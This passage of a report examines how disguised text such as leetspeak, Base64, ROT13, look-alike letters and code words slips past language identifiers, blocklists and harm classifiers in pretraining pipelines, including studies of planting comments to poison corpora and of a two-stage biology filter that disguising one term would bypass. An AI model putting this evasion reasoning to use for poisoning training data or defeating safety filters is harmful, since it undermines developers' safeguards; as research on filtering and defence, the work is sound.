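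Other disguised text ended up in the corpora of other languages. The Cherokee corpus contained English written in Cherokee characters that resemble Latin letters, and the Zhuang corpus contained German sentences with soft hyphens. In the Dimli corpus, the team found a sentence with formatting code inserted in the middle of words, which they considered deliberately obfuscated. They don't say why people wrote these texts, and much of the Cherokee lettering was probably decorative.

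The problem is worst for rare languages because false positives can far outnumber the real pages. In an example from Caswell and colleagues, a false positive rate of only 0.01% brings in about 10 million wrong pages along with 9,900 real ones. If one kind of disguised text resembles a rare language, it can make up most of the pages the identifier collects for that language.

Checking words as well as characters raised the median share of correct sentences substantially, to 52.5%. The team dropped any sentence in which fewer than 20% of the words appeared on a list for the language. A larger neural identifier, trained partly on the noisy crawl, raised the median to 71.2%. But it scored only 47% on Cherokee, against 95% for the word list, because it couldn't reject English written in Cherokee letters.

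### Labels for text in no language

Later identifiers added categories for noise. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) describes version 3.0 of GlotLID, which has more than 2,000 labels, including some for six kinds of web noise. Among these are spaced-out letters, badly converted PDFs and text decoded with the wrong character set. Some of the training examples are artificial, and those for spaced-out letters are easy to make because any text can be spaced out. A spaced-out page can now be labelled as noise instead of Lambadi.

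They also added 157 labels for writing systems they had no reliable text for, and trained the identifier on random strings of each system's characters. They did this because FastText stores character sequences in a limited number of slots. An unfamiliar sequence shares a slot with a familiar one, so text in a script missing from the training data can get a confident but meaningless score.

None of the six noise types is leetspeak, Base64 or ROT13, but other rules in the pipeline that Kargaran and colleagues built around GlotLID catch some of these. One rule flags text in which at least 20% of the characters are digits or punctuation, which covers thorough leetspeak. Another flags words of more than 100 characters, which covers unbroken Base64. The pipeline also identifies the language of each line separately and flags a document if at least 60% of its lines get a different label from the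 document as a whole. The pineapple page with one ROT13 paragraph would have at most one such line in six, too few for this rule to flag it.

The cleaning seems to have worked for ordinary noise. The team checked samples from 653 of the corpus's languages and found that, on average, 93% of the text was in the right language. But they didn't measure how much disguised text remained.

### How often a planted comment survives

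Someone trying to get text into a training corpus doesn't need to own a web page, because many sites let visitors comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would reach the finished data. Without posting anything on real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own (37.5 words on average), and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, a later version of the corpus.

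The paper reports a survival rate for each stage. The last column applies the rates in turn to 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that survives | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, words, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| English score above 0.65 and two stop words | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

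Each percentage refers only to the pages that passed the previous stage. The paper's wording is somewhat unclear on this, but the last three rates multiply to 5.5%, which is the paper's figure for surviving all the filtering. Multiplying the rates for all five stages gives 0.13%, not the 0.15% stated in the introduction.

Even 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the corpus. This comparison assumes that every page that allows comments has at least one.

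The comments were in plain English, so the study doesn't measure how well disguised text survives. But its results suggest that survival depends much more on the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments got through the filtering 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had GPT-4.1 reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Since these filters judge whole documents, a short disguised comment under a long English article should survive about as often as a plain one.

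Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this, plain-English claims survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. The rewriting might remove Base64 too. Its effect on leetspeak is harder to predict, because a model that can decode leetspeak might rewrite it in normal spelling, which would add the hidden meaning to the corpus in plain words.

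### What happens if developers filter less

These rules affect disguised text only while developers use them, and some evidence now suggests that very large models would do better without them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without widely used filters. Their main comparison used a sample of 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it.

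| Filter | Share of the text it keeps |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Stop words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English score | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results when little computation was used. With long enough training, though, models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better when trained on it than on any of the filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing as well with the unfiltered text as with most of the filtered versions. Every model was tested on how well it predicted three collections of fairly clean text, so the larger models' advantage didn't come from being tested on unfiltered text.

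Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk to the training data. Random strings of letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. Web pages with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training. The team suggests that a shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and that a large enough model can keep bad data from interfering with what it learns from good data.

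They predict that training on all of a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, unfiltered, would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations of computation, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their biggest sample had 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

Developers who followed this advice would keep the pages that the stop-word rule and the English score now remove, including nearly every page written wholly in ROT13, Base64 or thorough leetspeak. Nobody has measured how many such pages there are. Most of what the English filter discards is presumably text in other languages, so disguised pages could be a tiny share of the total. Lightly misspelled pages and short encoded passages would increase less, because many of them already get through.

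The experiments tested quality filters, so their results don't justify dropping harm filters. A developer could stop checking for stop words and still run a blocklist or a toxicity classifier. But those harm filters would then have to process whole pages of disguised text that cruder rules had been removing.

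## How blocklists and harm classifiers for training data miss disguised text

A web page can pass the language and quality rules and still contain material that developers don't want a model to learn, so many pipelines also filter for harmful content with blocklists and classifiers. Disguised text can get past both. In some pipelines, the classifier runs only on pages that the blocklist flags, so a page that the blocklist misses gets no further check.

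### Exact matching

A typical blocklist filter converts a page to lowercase, splits it into words at spaces and punctuation, and looks up each word in a table. The lookup is fast because it checks only for exact matches and doesn't measure how similar two strings are. If the table contains "pineapple", the filter still misses "p1neapple", which differs by one character.

Adding every disguised spelling to a blocklist soon becomes impractical. Suppose a writer can swap "i" and "l" for 1, "e" for 3 and "a" for 4. Five letters of "pineapple" then have two possible forms each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 spellings. If the writer can also use Cyrillic look-alikes for "p", "i", "e" and "a", there are 1,296. Allowing a soft hyphen in each of the eight gaps between letters multiplies that by 2⁸, to 331,776 spellings of one word. Normalization can reduce many of these to a single form.

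### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its builders removed every page that contained even one word from a public blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word anywhere on a page is enough to exclude it.

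Most of the removed pages weren't pornographic. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

Some altered spellings of the listed words stayed in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. They had three native speakers read a sample from C4. Of the pages that had passed the blocklist, the readers judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to generate. Many of these contained listed words that were respelled or had asterisks in place of some letters. The paper doesn't give a count, and the readers agreed only slightly on what was inappropriate, but the printed examples show that simple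 respellings got past the list.

### Why a word list and a classifier disagree

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured toxic language in ten corpora with two tools, a list of offensive terms and a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. The table shows the share of documents that each tool flagged in five of the corpora.

| Corpus | Word list | Classifier |
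|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| OpenWebText | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| OSCAR | 8.97% | 9.58% |
| The Pile | 7.67% | 8.27% |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 16.55% | 10.52% |

The word list matched almost nothing in C4 because the corpus's builders had already filtered it with a similar list. The remaining 5.74 percentage points could include at least two kinds of page other than disguised text.

Some pages are hostile but contain no blocklisted words. "People who grow pineapples shouldn't be allowed to have children" is offensive, but every word in it is ordinary. A blocklist can't detect the hostility, though a classifier may recognize it from the combination of words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that such subtleties explain the gap between the two methods.

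Other pages are false positives. The classifier scored each sentence separately, and a document counted as toxic if any sentence was flagged. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless sentences, and these errors were independent, it would count about 5.8% of harmless 20-sentence documents as toxic (1 − 0.997²⁰). That could account for the entire C4 figure.

The word list flagged more of the academic papers than the classifier did, the opposite of the gap in C4. A likely reason is that researchers use listed words neutrally, for example in papers on medicine or hate speech. Disguise can't explain this gap, and finding out how much of C4's gap it explains would require reading a sample of the pages that only the classifier flagged.

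### What a classifier can use

The classifiers that filter training data are usually small, and their designs fall into two broad types. Soldaini and colleagues used fastText to detect toxicity as well as language. A fastText classifier treats a page as a collection of features, mainly words and short word sequences, and largely ignores their order. With two possible labels, it in effect learns a weight sᵢ for each feature, which is positive if the feature is more typical of harmful text. It then averages the weights of the page's N features:

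probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ.

Suppose pineapples are a forbidden subject, and a 100-word page uses the word "pineapple" five times. If "pineapple" has a weight of 80 and every other word has a weight of −2, the average is (5 × 80 − 95 × 2) / 100 = 2.1, and the probability of harm is 89%. Now the writer changes all five to a spelling that was not in the training data. If the classifier uses only whole words, the new spelling has no weight and is left out of the average. The average falls to −2 and the probability to 12%.

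FastText can also use sequences of characters within words, which makes it less fragile because a lightly misspelled word keeps some of the original's sequences. "Pineapple" contains nine three-character sequences if the start and end of the word count as characters. "P1neapple" shares six of them, "p1n3appl3" shares two, and the ROT13 version shares none.

The other type is based on BERT, a neural network from 2018 that reads a passage as tokens and interprets each one in light of the others. One example is the toxicity classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training datasets. Such a model can use the context around a disguised word. In "Cut the top off a ripe p1n3appl3 and set it in a pot of soil", the other words suggest that the odd token sequence is the name of a fruit. The table shows what each type of classifier should be able to use, based on its design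 rather than on tests with disguised text.

| Disguise | FastText with character sequences | BERT-type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One character changed in a key word | Most of the word's sequences and all the other words | Familiar fragments and plain context |
| Leetspeak throughout the page | A few sequences | Unfamiliar fragments and little plain context |
| Spaced-out letters | Single letters | Single letters, in order |
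| Base64 or ROT13 throughout | Nothing, unless the training data included it | Nothing, unless the training data included it |
| Code word | The code word's own harmless weight and all the other words | Any mismatch between the code word and its context |

Even the better design depends on its labels. *Data, Data Everywhere* trained its classifier to reproduce the scores of Perspective API, Google's service for rating toxic comments, and evaluated it by how closely its scores matched Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. If Perspective misses a disguised insult, a classifier that matches it exactly will miss the insult too, and the miss will count as a success in this evaluation.

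### When the blocklist chooses what the classifier reads

The two-stage biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built works this way. Its steps in more detail are:

1. A large language model extracts specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, then checks that each term is relevant on its own. The team keeps a term only if these papers account for at least 40% of its occurrences, with the rest in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms.
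2. Documents with two or more listed terms go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT that can read 8,192 tokens at once. The program splits longer documents into chunks.
3. If any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter removes the document.

O'Brien and colleagues write "more than two" terms in one sentence of the paper, but two or more in its other descriptions and in their blog post summarizing the work.

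The classifier's threshold is set very low to avoid missing harmful documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. But a low threshold doesn't affect the roughly 92% of documents that never reached the classifier because they had too few listed terms.

Suppose the list contained "pineapple" and "bromelain", an enzyme found in pineapples. A page that uses both words goes to the classifier. If the writer changes "pineapple" to "p1neapple", the page has only one listed term and stays in the corpus, even if the classifier would have recognized the subject easily. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test disguised text, so this is an inference from the escalation rule. This gap matters more for short texts than for long ones. A scientific paper may contain dozens of listed terms, and its writer would have to disguise all but one, while a forum post may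 contain only two.

The filter's overall recall is the share of target documents that the blocklist passes to the classifier, multiplied by the share of those that the classifier flags. If the blocklist passed along 10% of the disguised target documents and the classifier flagged 95% of those, the filter would catch 9.5%. A better classifier could raise that to no more than 10%.

The blocklist had a recall of about 98% in the team's tests, but those tests could hardly have shown whether it misses disguised text. Most of the target documents were scientific papers or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures or exams. The team also added 1,027 target documents from the web, but the blocklist had already flagged all of them, so they added no misses. Recall was 98.02% without them and 98.21% with them, and both figures work out to about 194 missed documents.

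Using the blocklist first saved fairly little computation. The paper estimates that running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents, which were 8.42% of the total, took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations. Running it on every document would therefore have taken roughly 8 × 10²⁰, or 2.6% of the computation used to train the model. The true figure may be lower, since documents with several listed terms are probably longer than average. For a model of this size, the developers could have run the classifier on every document. They could also have run it on a random sample of the documents that the blocklist had passed, to get a rough idea of how many targets the blocklist was missing.

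For the two filtered models that the paper features most, the team didn't use the classifier in the main phase of pretraining and dropped every document with two or more terms on the blocklist. In the last phase of training, the team used the blocklist alone for one model and the full two-stage filter for the other.

### How well the filtered models resisted tampering

Despite these gaps, the filtering had a large effect. The team tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on questions about biology relevant to weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the two main filtered models got 24.4% and 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On a multiple-choice version, the scores fell less, from 43.0% to 35.4% and 34.0%. General knowledge scores barely changed.

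The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over about 10,000 training steps. The models improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that its internal processing of a dangerous subject breaks down. Its effect disappeared after a small amount of the same fine-tuning, and even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

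O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper-resistance instead of robustness, because they don't expect filtering to withstand an attacker with unlimited good data. The filtered models could also answer many of the questions when a passage in the prompt contained the answer.

A filter evidently doesn't have to catch every document to be useful. But this experiment used web text as the team found it, and nobody had tried to get biology text past this particular blocklist, so the result doesn't show how the filter would perform against deliberately disguised text.

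### An audit of four filters and three guard models

The most direct comparison of pretraining filters with safety classifiers is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which ran four filters and three guard models on sentences that mentioned a person's gender or regional origin. The sentences came from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl.

| System | Type |
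|---|---|
| HateBase | List of slurs |
| Shutterstock | List of mostly sexual words, used for C4 |
| Dolma | FastText toxicity classifier |
| HateBERT | BERT retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model from Meta |
| MD-Judge | Guard model from academic researchers |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model from Alibaba |

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two systems give the same label to a share p of the sentences, and chance alone would produce a share c, then

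κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed less with both, at 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Of the four filters, the crude C4 word list agreed best with the guard models, at 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three agreed only weakly with any guard model.

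Much of this disagreement comes from the systems' different purposes. A total of 257,210 sentences passed every filter, and each guard model labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect.

MD-Judge put 2,948 of the sentences that had passed all four filters, or about 1.1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful representation of groups, which three of the filters also target. This count depends entirely on MD-Judge's labels, because nobody checked all 2,948 by hand. If MD-Judge wrongly flags even 1.1% of harmless sentences in this way, all 2,948 could be false alarms. HateBERT also added little to the filtering, because at its default setting it flagged well under 1% of the sentences about nearly every group.

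The audit didn't test how well filters catch disguised text, and its sample probably contained little of it. The team kept only documents that a language identifier recognized as English, and it found many of the sentences by searching for normally spelled words for genders and nationalities. Most of the harmful sentences that the filters missed were therefore probably written in ordinary words. One example in the paper, an advertisement for cannabis gummies, passed every filter even though it stated its subject openly.

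### Removing too much

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether they would remove each one from a training corpus. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these rates may not hold for the web as a whole. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. Still, much of what they wanted to keep was clearly useful, including practical health information and political opinions.

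Filters wrongly remove more pages on some subjects, and by some writers, than others. In the audit, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates come from a sample with an unusually large share of flagged text, so only the difference between the groups is informative. HateBase and the Dolma classifier flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people, so the results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that all the systems flag marginalized groups too often.

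Dodge and colleagues found a similar problem with dialects. They estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The C4 blocklist removed 42% of the pages labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English.

The dialect labels are unreliable, however. Deas and colleagues used the same model, and their readers found features of African American Language in fewer than half the pages it had rated at least 50% likely to be in that dialect. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so part of the 42% may reflect how the blocklist treats pages about hip-hop. But other filters show a similar bias. Of the 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove web text labeled African American Language than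 text labeled White Mainstream English.

Adding variant spellings to a blocklist can widen the gap between groups in the share of harmless pages removed. If a single listed word is enough to remove a page, each new entry can only increase the number of pages removed. Suppose a list has 100 entries, and each appears independently in 0.02% of one group's harmless pages and 0.1% of another's. The list removes 2% of the first group's harmless pages and 9.5% of the second's. If the developers add three variants of each entry, each as common as the original, the losses rise to 7.7% and 33%. The gap grows from 7.5 percentage points to about 25.

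The variants may well be more common in the second group's writing. People who write a dialect often spell words as they say them, such as "goin" for "going", so a respelling that looks like evasion to a developer may be some writers' normal spelling. The new entries would also catch TikTok creators who write "seggs" in sex education videos and people who replace letters with asterisks to be polite, because an entry matches the spelling whether or not the page is harmful.

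Developers can lose fewer harmless pages by requiring two listed terms before removing a page, or by using the list only to choose which pages to run a classifier on. They can then add many variants to the list without automatically losing every page that contains one. But the classifier has to distinguish dialect, or an asterisk used for politeness, from an attempt to hide something, and the results from Deas and colleagues suggest that many current filters would still remove too much text written in dialect.

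## What models learn from the text that filters miss

A disguised document that gets past the filters matters only if the model learns something usable from it. A person who reads a page about growing "p1neapples" learns about growing pineapples. A language model might too, or it might associate the advice only with the spelling "p1neapple" and answer a plainly worded question no better than before. The number of documents also matters, since even a model that learns easily from disguised text may gain little from a few pages of it.

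### Learning a text from altered copies

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested what happens when a filter removes a passage but leaves variants of it. They pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and counted the opening 50-token passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters had memorized 151,598 passages.

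The team removed memorized 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of the passages. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens (an n-gram) with a memorized passage. After exact filtering, the new models could still complete about 40% of the removed passages. After the 5-token filter, they could complete about 1%, but that filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

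The team searched the training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages of the missing text and found some for each one, so the models hadn't composed the text independently. One passage came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with small differences, such as "where in" for "wherein". The passages that survived the 5-token filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as multiplication tables and the alphabet.

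A filter that matches exact strings can therefore leave in enough variants for a model to learn the original. These variants were accidental, though, and most of their words were unchanged. To test heavier alterations, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 altered copies of each of three recent texts, including a newspaper excerpt and a company blog post, each about 250 tokens long. They then fine-tuned existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the copies. They counted a completion as a success if it was more than 90% similar to the original.

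| Alteration | What "Cut the top off a ripe pineapple" might become | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short chunks surrounded by random tokens | lamp seven the top off river blue | Mostly failed with 25-token chunks; some models succeeded with 100 |
| Random tokens in place of some of the originals | Cut lamp top off river ripe seven | Even the smallest model succeeded with half the tokens replaced |
| Random capitals | cUt tHE Top oFF a RiPe piNEaPPle | Generally succeeded |
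| Random tokens and random capitals | cUt lamp Top oFF river RiPe seven | Succeeded, though less often with small models |

The random capitals are the closest to leetspeak. They can change nearly every token while leaving the text readable to a person. Larger models were generally better at recovering the original.

Learning from disguised text would be much harder during pretraining. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of versions of one short text, while a disguised forum post may appear once among billions of documents. These models had also finished pretraining, so they had probably learned that "piNEaPPle" and "pineapple" are the same word.

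The alterations also varied from copy to copy. If random tokens replace half the originals in each of the 2,000 copies, each original token still appears in about 1,000 of them, and the model can learn it as the most common token at that position. If a group always writes "hedgehog" for "pineapple", the most common word at that position is "hedgehog". Reciting a text also doesn't show that a model can use the information in it.

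### When disguised text shares no tokens with plain text

No published study appears to have pretrained a model on leetspeak, Base64 or ROT13 and then tested whether it could use that knowledge in plain English. The closest is *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026). They gave every token in the vocabulary a twin with a different ID, then trained models on a corpus with half its text in the original tokens and half in the twins. The twin text is English in a code that replaces each token with another.

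To track what the models learned from each half, the team added 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Some facts appeared only in plain English, some only in code, and others in both or neither, with 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each version where they appeared. The models then answered multiple-choice questions. If a fact appeared P times in plain English and C times in code, the team estimated

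accuracy in plain English = α + β₁P + β₂C.

The transfer score is 100 × β₂ / β₁. A score of 100% means reading a fact in code helps as much as reading it in plain English, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Each published score is the average of this score and the score for transfer in the opposite direction.

| Text mixed with plain English | Parameters | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| English in twin tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
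| English in twin tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| English in the usual tokens, with their meanings shuffled | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | 360 million | −0.3% |
| Arabic with each word replaced by an English equivalent | 360 million | 12.6% |

The small negative scores are probably noise around zero. The models learned coded English as a separate language and kept its facts separate too, even though the grammar and meaning were identical. Sharing a set of tokens didn't help when the tokens meant different things.

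Standard training evidently doesn't lead a model to discover that two codes are equivalent, but a model can learn to do so under other conditions. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes a model that assigns no fixed meaning to any character and works out letter-substitution ciphers from context.

Most disguised text has more in common with its plain version than the twin tokens have with each other. Gaber and colleagues also made each pair of twins share part of their embedding, the list of numbers a model stores for a token. Transfer was 8.6% when the twins shared a fifth of the embedding and 82.7% when they shared half. A disguise might therefore hide very little from a model that partly associates it with the plain word. But the experiment gave every pair the same overlap, while a leetspeak page leaves some words untouched and changes others beyond recognition.

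The corpus also had far more coded text than a real one would. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained smaller models on two copies of English with separate tokens and varied the proportions. With equal amounts, the models did slightly worse on each copy than they would have if trained on it alone. With a 90/10 split, they predicted the rare copy as well as if they had read about twice as much of it, but did no better on the common copy.

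If disguised text behaves like the rare copy, training on plain English helps the model understand disguised text, but training on disguised text adds little to its general command of plain English. Schäfer and colleagues didn't test whether individual facts transfer, but they found that the model represented the two copies more similarly at a 90/10 split than at 50/50, so facts might transfer more easily when disguised text is rare.

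Shared words also seem to help knowledge transfer between real languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) suggests that facts transfer more easily when the names in them are the same in both languages, as with the link between France and Paris in English and French. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred knowledge much better between languages that use the same script. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed selected facts from a model's Persian training data but left them in the English data. The model could recall only a small fraction of these facts in Persian, mostly those about subjects that were common in the English text.

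By this reasoning, a model should learn more from a page that disguises one word than from a page written entirely in ROT13. In "Cut the top off a ripe p1n3appl3 and set it in a pot of soil", the instructions are in plain English and only the fruit's name is disguised. The same is true if the page uses a code word for the fruit, such as "hedgehog". The model can learn the procedure in either case, but nobody has tested how often it would apply the procedure to pineapples.

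A model can retain knowledge it learned from coded text even when that knowledge doesn't transfer to plain English. The models that Gaber and colleagues trained could answer questions written in code about facts they had read in code. A developer who tests a filtered model only in plain English could therefore miss knowledge that a user can reach by writing in the right code.

### How little text can be enough

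OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was an early sign that models can learn from text that filters miss. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training data, but some English pages still contained short French phrases, often with a remark about what the French would say. GPT-2 learned some basic French from these phrases. They were easier to learn from than an unexplained code because they were in ordinary French and the surrounding English often gave clues to their meaning.

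In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens.

The researchers labeled tokens as medical using a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into interpretable features, marking the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. In one version of the filter, medical tokens stayed in the input of the model being trained, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

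Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown. They estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 as much computation when the filter replaced medical tokens, and about 1/30 as much when it removed documents. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its biology score fell slightly.

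The gap is probably large partly because document filtering leaves medical sentences in pages that are mostly about something else. A disguised paragraph on an otherwise harmless page could get through the same way. A token filter can remove such a paragraph and keep the rest of the page, but only if its classifier detects the disguise.

The slowdown grew with model size, but 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few examples that filters miss. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in what a model learns when the model's size, or the share of a given kind of text in its training mix, passes a threshold. So an amount of missed text that does no harm in a small model may do harm in a larger one.

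A filtered model can quickly catch up with an unfiltered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, equal to about 0.0005% of the text used in pretraining, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

This result doesn't show that 100,000 missed tokens would undo a filter, because the fine-tuning text was plainly worded and came all at once, after pretraining. Part of the improvement may also have come from learning how medical papers are written, which lowers the loss without adding much medical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one on biology questions after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens.

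### Random errors and systematic misses

To see how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier's accuracy is a and a share r of its labels is flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and flipping a tenth of the labels raises that error rate to 18.8%. Small increases in error made the filter much less effective at first, but further increases mattered less once the error rate was high.

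Research has found that a stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier. It also removes more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This works on disguised text only if the classifier scores it at least slightly higher than harmless text. If the code word "hedgehog" scores no higher than any other animal name, a stricter threshold will remove a lot of ordinary medical or botanical writing before it removes the coded posts.

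Random flips don't reproduce the pattern of errors that disguised text causes. Suppose a corpus contains a million harmful documents, of which 2% are disguised, and the filter has a recall of 0.98 on plain documents and 0.30 on disguised ones. It misses 19,600 of the 980,000 plain documents and 14,000 of the 20,000 disguised ones. Disguised documents therefore make up about 42% of the harmful documents the model trains on, up from 2% before filtering. The filter's overall recall is still 96.6%, so anyone who checked only that figure would miss the problem.

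Improving the filter on plain text alone makes the imbalance greater:

| Recall on plain documents | Plain documents missed | Disguised documents missed | Disguised share of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98,000 | 14,000 | 12.5% |
| 0.98 | 19,600 | 14,000 | 41.7% |
| 0.995 | 4,900 | 14,000 | 74.1% |

These shares count documents, not how much the model learns from them. If a disguised document taught the model only 5% as much as a plain one, the 14,000 would have the same effect as 700 plain documents, or about 3% of the total effect in the middle row. If it taught 80% as much, they would have the same effect as 11,200, or about 36%. The transfer scores that Gaber and colleagues measured span this whole range, so someone would have to measure the transfer from disguised text directly to determine how much it matters.

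Systematic misses also cluster by subject. Suppose 100 documents explain a particular technique. The filter leaves about two of them if they are all in plain English, but about 70 if everyone who discusses the technique always uses code. The model then gets 35 times as many chances to learn the technique, which an average over the whole corpus does not show.

Within a document, random errors in a token filter let through isolated words, while a disguise that defeats the classifier can let through a whole set of instructions. Tests that use random errors could therefore understate the damage from disguised text. They could also overstate it, because the words that random errors let through are in plain English, which the model can learn from without decoding.

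### Training methods that allow for missed labels

Ordinary filtering depends on the assumption that any text the filter keeps is safe to learn from, but gradient routing does not. Normal training uses a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters to improve its predictions. With gradient routing, unlabeled text can change the whole model, but text labeled as unwanted mainly changes a reserved part, which the developers delete after training.

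Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found that gradient routing can work even when many labels are missing. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labeled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

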